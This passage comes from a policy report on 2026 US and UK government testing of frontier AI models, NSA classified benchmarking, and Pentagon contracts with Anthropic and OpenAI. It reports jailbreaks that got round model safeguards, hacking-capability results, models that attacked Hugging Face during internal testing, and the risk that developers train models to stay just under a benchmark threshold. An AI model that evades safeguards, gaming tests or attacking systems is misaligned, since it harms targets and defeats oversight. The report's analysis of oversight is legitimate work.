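The Commerce Department as a whole has more power than CAISI. In June 2026 Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and a letter he signed led the company to take down its Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Export control is a legal power separate from the testing agreements, and it is unclear whether any CAISI result influenced the decision. Still, a developer that shows CAISI a dangerous capability is showing it to an office whose head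 reports, through NIST, to the official who can restrict the model's export. That could make companies take feedback more seriously or be more careful about what they show.

### What the public has learned from the American tests

CAISI says it completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including assessments made both before and after models were released. It has not published a list, so it is unclear how many models it tested or how thorough the tests were.

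The fullest official accounts for American models are the two joint reports from 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The institutes tested both models on biology, hacking and software development, and compared them with earlier models. They also tested Claude's safeguards and found that publicly known tricks got round the built-in ones in most cases. They noted that other companies' models had the same weakness. Anthropic had released the upgraded model four weeks before the report came out, so the findings could inform customers only after their first decision to use it.

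Most of the detailed evaluations CAISI has published since then concern Chinese models. In its September 2025 study of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get round safeguards). The American models used for comparison complied with 8%. CAISI published another evaluation of a DeepSeek model on 1 May 2026, four days before it announced the new testing agreements.

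There is an innocent explanation for this pattern, since anyone can download these Chinese models, so CAISI needs no agreement to test them and owes their makers no confidentiality. But as a result, Americans can learn much more from their government about the weaknesses of models that relatively few of them use than about the weaknesses of the models most of them use. The comparison figures also tend to make American companies look good. The companies may well deserve it, but the public can't check that against the results that remain confidential.

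### The missing announcement and the pause in publishing

CAISI's announcement of the Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreements stayed online for less than a week. On 11 May 2026 the link led to an error page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), and later redirected to CAISI's general website. Copies of the text survive. The department does not appear to have restored the announcement at its old address, and no official explanation is known.

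The most likely explanation is a dispute inside the administration. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes the removal as one episode in a three-way fight between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials who favoured the industry. An announcement that made CAISI the industry's main contact in government would have been awkward while others wanted that role. This is an inference, and an ordinary mistake would look much the same from outside. The removal does not seem to have ended the agreements, since CAISI still lists making voluntary agreements among its duties.

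In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June 2026 order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. They were reportedly concerned that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing models and sharing results within the government.

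The concern is reasonable for a report about a flaw the developer has not yet fixed. It is much less convincing for a report that gives only scores or describes a flaw the developer has already fixed, like the one in ChatGPT Agent. A general pause treats both kinds of report alike, although an editor with a security clearance could separate them.

Objections came from the president's own party. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported the National Security Agency's involvement. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The same argument applies to American products, though Budd did not say so. By August, members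 of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

In November an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This is broadly right but slightly too strong. A week after the reports of the pause, CAISI posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Z.ai had released on 16 June. On 24 November NIST also asked for public comments on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with a deadline of 22 February. "Uplift" normally means how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. So the administration evidently accepts that CAISI can discuss its methods in public, and can publish results when the model is Chinese.

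The institute is also in a weak position to argue for more openness. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, reportedly lasted four days as its director in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more money and attention. Both could happen, but while the reports remain unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened them.

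### How Britain's institute gets access

Britain started earlier, and the first promises of access it received were also informal. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. That November he launched the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute gives it a right of access to models.

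The promises were slow to produce results. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer that had allowed anything close to access before release. Within a few months, Anthropic had let the British institute test the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. By the end of the year, the two institutes were testing models together.

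The British procedure is much like the American one, including the use of model versions without safeguards. In a February 2024 account of its approach, the institute explains that it is not a regulator and does not certify any system as safe. So when a company advertises that the institute tested its model, this means only that the testers had access to it, not that they were satisfied.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the technical report that accompanied the model in April 2026, the British testers took about six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the institute could not confirm that the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model anyway. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but a regulator with the power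 to approve releases would probably have asked for another test first.

### What Britain publishes

The institute was cautious at first. In May 2024 it published results for five leading models without naming them, and reported that basic jailbreaks worked on all five. The results described the state of the industry without embarrassing any particular company. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also focused on trends across models. The best models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024. The testers still found a jailbreak for every system they examined, but for one kind of biological misuse, this took more than seven hours on one model, compared with ten minutes on a model released six months earlier.

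In April 2026 the institute published a more specific evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, within a week of the company announcing the model. Mythos succeeded on 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The testers cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected one.

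This was the model whose abilities had alarmed officials in Washington, and it was part of the reported case for the American pause. Yet the British evaluation was very little help to an attacker, because it contained scores and a description of the kind of test but no instructions. A company's security staff could still learn from it that they should prepare for automated attacks. The evaluation is a strong counterexample to the idea that any public report on a powerful model is too dangerous, although it doesn't prove that every CAISI report would be as harmless.

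The British institute has not published its detailed access terms with developers, so it is unclear whether a company can object to the release of a finding. There is also no complete public record of which models the institute has tested. When it publishes an unflattering result about one model, readers therefore cannot tell whether it withheld a worse one about another.

### The British government's memoranda

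The British government has published three other agreements with the same developers on its website: a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025, one with OpenAI that July and one with Google DeepMind in December. Publication makes them more open than the CAISI agreements, but they mostly cover subjects other than testing.

The Anthropic memorandum deals mostly with using AI in public services. OpenAI's covers possible investment in British data centres and uses of its models in areas such as justice, defence and education. Google DeepMind's includes an automated laboratory for materials science and early access to scientific models for British researchers. All three mention sharing research or technical information with the AI Security Institute. The memoranda are not legally binding, and none of them sets a deadline for a company to hand over a model or requires anyone to publish what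 the testers find.

Britain has published the agreements that reveal little about testing, but not the detailed testing terms. Unlike the American announcements, the memoranda show how many things the government wants from these companies at once. Ministers hope that a developer will build data centres, improve public services and submit its models for inspection. Even if the institute's testers are entirely independent in their daily work, their ministry would find it awkward to fall out with a company whose investment it wants. Foxglove, a British campaign group, called the OpenAI memorandum hopelessly vague.

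In August 2025, sixty MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Developers had agreed there to be open about how governments and other outsiders take part in testing. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its fuller safety documentation only weeks later. The signatories wanted the company to publish such reports at release and to name the outside bodies that had tested the model.

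Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. That may have been true, but it did not answer the complaint. The institute had published no report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so people had to take Google's word for what the government had done and whether its testers had found anything worrying.

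## Why did the June 2026 order give a classified test to the National Security Agency?

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the central role in the new programme to the National Security Agency (NSA), although the United States already had a civilian institute, CAISI, for testing unreleased models. He most likely chose the NSA because his officials were alarmed about hacking. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems and helps protect American military and intelligence networks, so its staff can judge an attack better than almost anyone at CAISI. The best tests of hacking ability may also depend on secrets that only such an agency holds. That is a good reason to classify the test, but a much weaker reason to hide which models the programme covers or how officials choose the organisations that get them early.

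### The model Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software, but declined to release it to the public. It first gave the model to selected institutions so that they could prepare for a general release, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic estimated that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months, as The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks* reports.

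That estimate helps explain why the White House got involved. Anthropic's caution could only delay the danger. OpenAI later announced models with similar abilities, and no federal law would have stopped another developer from releasing one to the public. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the Mythos announcement was the event that alarmed Washington and led the White House to back some safety measures after all.

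The spy agencies and the Commerce Department also competed over who should do the testing, according to Machine Brief's *White House's AI Plan*, which summarises reporting by *The Washington Post*. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, reportedly called it "insane" to deny the intelligence agencies early access, though he wanted Commerce to have a say too. In May, Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the NSA might handle classified testing of models that developers offered.

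The NSA, however, has a stake in the models it judges, because a model that finds flaws in software is also useful for spying. On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, later told a conference, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). It is proper for a spy agency to want good software, but the NSA also sets the threshold above which the government asks for early access, which gives it a reason to set the threshold low.

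### What the bargaining changed

The order Trump signed in June was very similar to the draft he had abandoned in May. It cut the access period from 90 days to 30, and BGR found only one other notable difference. The order added the commerce secretary to the chain of consultation, whereas the May draft had gone directly to the director of NIST, who works for the secretary. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the two texts almost identical and the shorter period "a very small" concession.

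The 60-day reduction probably mattered more to developers than Ball allowed. Leading companies release new models every few weeks or months, so a model held for 90 days might reach customers when its successor was nearly ready. The shorter period gives testers less time to find a subtle problem. Neither change affected the classified test or the NSA's control of it.

### What Section 3 provides

The order sets out the programme in less than a page, all in Section 3. Under part (a), officials must build a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The order does not otherwise define that term. Because the test covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, although CAISI might still examine it under its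 own agreements.

The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. None of these officials has a veto. The Commerce Department is not on this list, though it is among those consulted on the section as a whole. The wording leaves unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, which seems the more natural reading.

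Developers have no right to learn the result, and officials share assessments with them and with researchers "as appropriate". The NSA doesn't need a developer's permission to assess a model, and it could run the test on any model already on the market. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that companies can't opt out of this part, since the order tells the agency to build the test. A designation alone imposes no duty on the company. It is more than a warning, because another section of the order encourages officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models to defend themselves.

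Part (b) contains the voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". In the White House text, the 30 days come before that release, not before the later public release, as press accounts often describe it. The order doesn't limit how long a model may stay with the trusted partners before public release, so the whole delay could be much longer than a month. It also sets no minimum period of government access, so a developer could offer two days. Part (b) contains no instructions for what should happen if the testers find something alarming.

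Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These seem intended mainly to protect the developer, which is giving the government a valuable product. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. In 2017 unknown people published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and within weeks criminals used one of them, EternalBlue, in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The requirement on "use" could be the most important, because it might settle whether the NSA may only test a model or may also spy with it, which the order leaves to the framework.

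The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The order states that early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it gives no criteria for choosing between a bank, a power company and a software firm. Developers were already releasing models to selected organisations before the framework existed. On 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5, a later model in the series, to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, while OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with only about 20 approved organisations. There may have been a good technical reason for the difference, but neither the full lists nor the criteria are public.

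Part (c) rules out mandatory licensing, which concedes little because, as Just Security argues, courts would quickly have blocked a licensing system that no statute authorized. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the benchmark "the scaffolding" that a workable mandatory system would need. If Congress ever wants to license models by their hacking ability, the NSA may already have a way to measure it.

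### What happened after the August deadline

Officials finished the framework by 1 August but had not published it by mid-October. They went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies at a White House meeting on 4 August.

The six large companies probably accepted the terms in some form, but there is no official list of participants and no signed document that outsiders can read. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described a meeting where companies that might choose to take part reviewed a draft. Two days later, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the same meeting agreed to the arrangement. Kosiba did not name the participants when he spoke later in August.

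The framework's contents are known only from leaks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of the last two terms. The order's definition differs slightly because it mentions only hacking ability. The two definitions could be consistent if the NSA's test decides what counts as a national security risk, but they could also diverge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them.

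Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own employees. If that is right, the framework would restrict developers more than the order suggests, because they use unreleased models in their own work and a month without one would slow them down. The limit would also reduce the danger of a model causing harm before its release. OpenAI was internally testing the models that attacked Hugging Face in July, which included an unreleased one.

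The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, which is hard to reconcile with the programme's purpose. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, so checking it before release is more important. The exclusion matters less for Chinese open models, because their makers were unlikely to volunteer and the NSA can download the models itself. For American open models, it seems to be a policy choice. On the day officials told companies about the exclusion, Cairncross, the national cyber director, said he wanted American open-source AI to win "preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

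Open-source developers disagree about whether being left out hurts them. Some expect customers to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval, while others see an advantage in facing fewer obstacles than the leading companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that missed the August briefing has to decide whether to join without having read the terms.

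No designation of a covered model is public. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is an obvious candidate. It was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for hacking ability under its own safety policy, and the company slowed the release for more testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It is not known whether the NSA reached the same conclusion or had the model for 30 days.

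### What a secret threshold does

The security case for hiding the test questions is strong. If the NSA checks whether a model can find unpublished flaws, publishing the questions would reveal those flaws to every attacker. Attackers would also learn which techniques the government can recognise and, by omission, which it can't. A published test would also soon stop working, because developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, or the answers could spread across the internet and end up in training data by accident.

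The case for hiding the threshold is weaker, and it depends on how much detail officials would have to give. OpenAI publishes a description of its own "critical" level, which is roughly a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That description seems unlikely to help an attacker. Officials could reasonably keep a precise score secret, because a rival state might learn from it how capable a model must be before they doubt American defences. But they could still publish a plain description of the threshold without giving the score.

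The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats similar models the same way. Suppose two companies build models that are about equally good at hacking, and the agency designates only one. The first company is asked to wait a month and to agree with officials on its early customers, while the second starts selling. The first may know its own result but not its rival's. Outsiders can't tell whether the rival's model was weaker or the rival has friends in the White House. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm with many technology clients, advises that developers have limited ability to challenge a designation because the record is classified and the standard is undefined.

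Error is a worry as well as favouritism. The Federation of American Scientists argues that tests of AI models often contain mistakes, and that nobody outside the agencies can catch one here because the official who sets the standard also applies it. Legislators who don't know the threshold can't tell whether it is too low to be worth the delay or too high to catch anything. Even the Congressional Research Service, which explains such things to Congress, could report in July only that the order did not define the term.

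Ball offered a less flattering explanation, betting that officials classified the test to hide their failure to agree on anything better than 10^26 computing operations, the crude measure of training effort in Biden's order. No public evidence supports this, but the government can't easily disprove it while the threshold stays secret. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the European Union's practice of publishing its criteria for classifying models under the AI Act. The contrast is slightly unfair, because the best-known European criterion is also a measure of computation, which is safe to publish because it reveals so little about what a model can do.

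The NSA's history supports both sides. In the 1970s it advised IBM on a cipher called the Data Encryption Standard. The reasons for part of the design stayed secret, and critics suspected a deliberate weakness. Around 1990 academic cryptographers published a powerful new method of attack and found that the cipher resisted it unusually well, because its designers had already known about the method. In the 2000s the agency promoted a random-number generator that outside experts suspected of containing a back door, and NIST dropped it in 2014 after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion. The secrecy had an honest purpose in the first case and probably a dishonest one in the second. Outsiders took years to learn this even though they could study the published algorithms, and they have nothing comparable to study for the AI benchmark.

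The watchdog group Protect Democracy sued four agencies over the framework in September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they accepted and the criteria for granting or withholding access, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. An attacker would learn little from most of the requested information, although a list of trusted partners might show whose systems were worth breaking into to steal a model. Officials could withhold that list and still publish the criteria for getting onto it.

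## What do the military and intelligence contracts settle out of public view?

Military and intelligence contracts settle what the armed forces may do with an AI model, including whether they may use it to watch Americans or to pick targets. Congress has written few rules about AI for either purpose, so the wording of a contract matters more than it does for most Pentagon purchases. Outsiders rarely see that wording. Much of what they know comes from an early 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, because the government filed its emails with the company in open court.

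### The four awards of 2025

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave two-year awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025). The $200 million for each company is a ceiling, and the department did not promise to spend it. When it announced OpenAI's award, it committed only about $2 million.

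The companies and the department described the work vaguely. Anthropic wrote that it would "prototype frontier AI capabilities that advance U.S. national security". An official notice of OpenAI's award mentioned "warfighting and enterprise domains", which could cover tasks as different as planning air strikes and filling in forms.

The military also had access to the models outside these awards. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Defense Department used special versions called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Those companies had to accept Anthropic's usage policy, so agreements between private firms set some of the main limits on military use of Claude.

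### How an other transaction agreement works

Anthropic's and OpenAI's awards were other transaction agreements. The name comes from the statute, which lets the department enter into transactions "other than" ordinary contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. Congress first gave this power to NASA in 1958 and extended it to military prototypes in the 1990s, hoping to attract companies that found normal defence contracting too slow and intrusive.

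Typically, an office describes a problem and companies propose solutions. The office picks one or more and negotiates the terms almost from scratch, including who owns the results and when the government pays. If the prototype succeeds, the department can give the same company a production contract without another competition, as long as it held one for the first agreement.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchases, does not apply to these agreements. The company is exempt from the government's special accounting standards and the standard patent rules, and it usually doesn't have to certify its costs. Officials need to hold a competition only as far as is practicable. A losing bidder generally can't complain to the Government Accountability Office, except to argue that officials should not have used this kind of agreement.

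Some controls remain. When the department made the four awards, an agreement worth more than $100 million needed written approval from a senior procurement official, and one worth more than $500 million required advance notice to Congress's defence committees. Each award fell well below the second threshold, although together they could reach $800 million. Officials could therefore bring all but one or two of the leading American developers into military work without telling the committees first. This doesn't suggest evasion, since the department was dealing with four separate companies.

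The flexibility makes sense for prototypes, because nobody knows at the start exactly what the department will need. It also leaves more for the negotiators to decide. A standard contract for trucks contains hundreds of clauses that officials wrote in advance and published, but no such clauses existed for how far the military may rely on a language model.

### Detecting questions about nuclear weapons

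Some national security partnerships do not involve combat. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, began testing in 2024 whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear bomb. In August 2025 the agency and Anthropic announced that they had developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones.

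The agency's experts could recognize a dangerous question but could not fully explain to Anthropic how they did so, since much of what they knew was classified. They drew up a list of warning signs that they could share. Anthropic used the list to write several hundred artificial conversations, some about weapons and others about subjects such as nuclear power and medicine. In a test on these conversations, the classifier flagged about 95% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms.

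Real conversations were harder to classify. Anthropic reported that the classifier flagged some harmless discussions when nuclear issues were in the news, so the company had to add a second check that looked at groups of conversations together. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running, which was a better sign that it worked.

The case for secrecy here is about as strong as it can be for any arrangement between a developer and an agency, because a full list of warning signs would teach people how to avoid them. The partners still published the method and the results. Even so, the project depended on good relations between the company and the executive. In March 2026 the NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders, according to the District Court for the Northern District of California.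 It is unclear whether these covered the classifier.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The agency was following an order from Trump, who had lost patience with Anthropic over two sentences in its usage policy. Anthropic's policy for military customers was already looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and conduct some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine can select and attack people without human control.

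For most of that time the Defense Department raised no security objection. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. But in autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's main AI platform, and officials demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

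Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December until early March. Amodei objected that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, a technical judgement that could change with a better model. He also objected to its use for surveillance, arguing that AI made possible things that existing law "was not written to address", and a better model would make that problem worse.

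On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Relations between the department and Anthropic got worse after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, that month. The legal website Lawfare discussed reports that the forces had used Claude in the operation and that someone at Anthropic had asked questions about it. Michael later told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation he did not name. Amodei had assured the department that the company had no objection.

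On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

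Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

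### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's order. It later published only excerpts of the contract on its website. Under the main excerpt, the department "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes". OpenAI also listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions about people.

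How much these limits restrict the Defense Department depends on their exact terms. The published wording bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The relevant policy, a 2023 directive, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. It is unclear from the excerpts alone whether a court would read the contract that way.

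A few days later, after criticism from its own staff and others, OpenAI negotiated an additional clause. Under it, the department "shall not" intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. This is an improvement because American agencies have bought such data without a warrant. However, the word "intentionally" could still allow surveillance that officials regard as incidental.

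OpenAI also relied on technical safeguards. It would run the models only in the cloud, which makes them harder to build into a weapon, and keep its own safety filters in place and its security-cleared staff involved. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to Anthropic's employees, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Without the full text of the contract, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI got most of what Anthropic wanted or accepted the demand that Anthropic refused.

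On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven more companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks, as Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. By then more than 1.3 million defence personnel had used GenAI.mil.

### Why two courts reached opposite conclusions

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth had designated the company under two statutes. The law required it to challenge them in different courts, and the rulings went in opposite directions:

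| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, originally passed in the 2011 defence act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes; the law concerns covert acts by an adversary | No; its motive is irrelevant |
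| What happened next | Officials were expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that they had denied the company a fair hearing. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the result. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't reach or change a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. Government lawyers then argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version before delivery.

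Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work, but Lin found that Hegseth sent six identical letters that didn't discuss any. Department rules also call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier and rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

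The Washington court had signalled a different approach in April, when it refused to suspend the second designation. The judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against court interference in a military supply decision during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September two of the three judges held that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The quotation comes from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court.

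Differences in wording explain part of the conflict. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system, while the 2018 act refers to "any person" and includes the milder verb "manipulate". The majority took "manipulate" to mean controlling something skilfully, which need not involve malice. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate, deceptive subversion. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "supply-chain risk". Under the majority's reading, a company can apparently become a security risk by openly enforcing terms that the department considers unreasonable.

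On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the petition (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has overturned three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

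The second designation stands for now. In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But Lin noted news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, a month after Hegseth declared the company a risk.

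### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic. Voters elect the president, who appoints the defense secretary, and both must obey laws that Congress passed, whereas nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and one episode gives the accusation some support. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, which it probably was, but a commander facing an incoming missile could hardly wait for the company to grant an exception.

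Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that government lawyers also argued that neither the military nor its other suppliers could depend on a company that might withdraw for ideological reasons. That is a sensible reason to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why the department had to stop other contractors from dealing with Anthropic in unrelated business. The government later conceded that no statute allowed that part of Hegseth's order.

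Anthropic argued that it knew how its models fail and should be free to refuse to sell them for work they can't do safely. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. The safety argument supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the limit on surveillance, which rested mainly on a judgement about civil liberties.

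A company's limits work poorly as public policy because they last only until a competitor sells without them. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic wins in court, it may recover its business, but Americans will be no better protected against surveillance that uses another company's model.

The weakness of "all lawful uses" is that it leaves the choice to the department wherever Congress has not legislated, even though it sounds like deference to Congress. For example, in April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Officials can therefore still lawfully buy this data, and since 2026 they have had much better software to use with it.

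Congress is best placed to settle the question, because a statute would bind the department whichever company supplied the model. Congress could do much of this without predicting how AI will develop. A warrant rule for purchased data would work without mentioning AI, and Congress could turn the department's policy on human judgement into law. Technical limits are harder to legislate, and a contract may be the only instrument flexible enough to set them. Congress could still set a minimum and leave the company and the department to negotiate stricter limits.

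### What the Maven system and the Minab strike reveal

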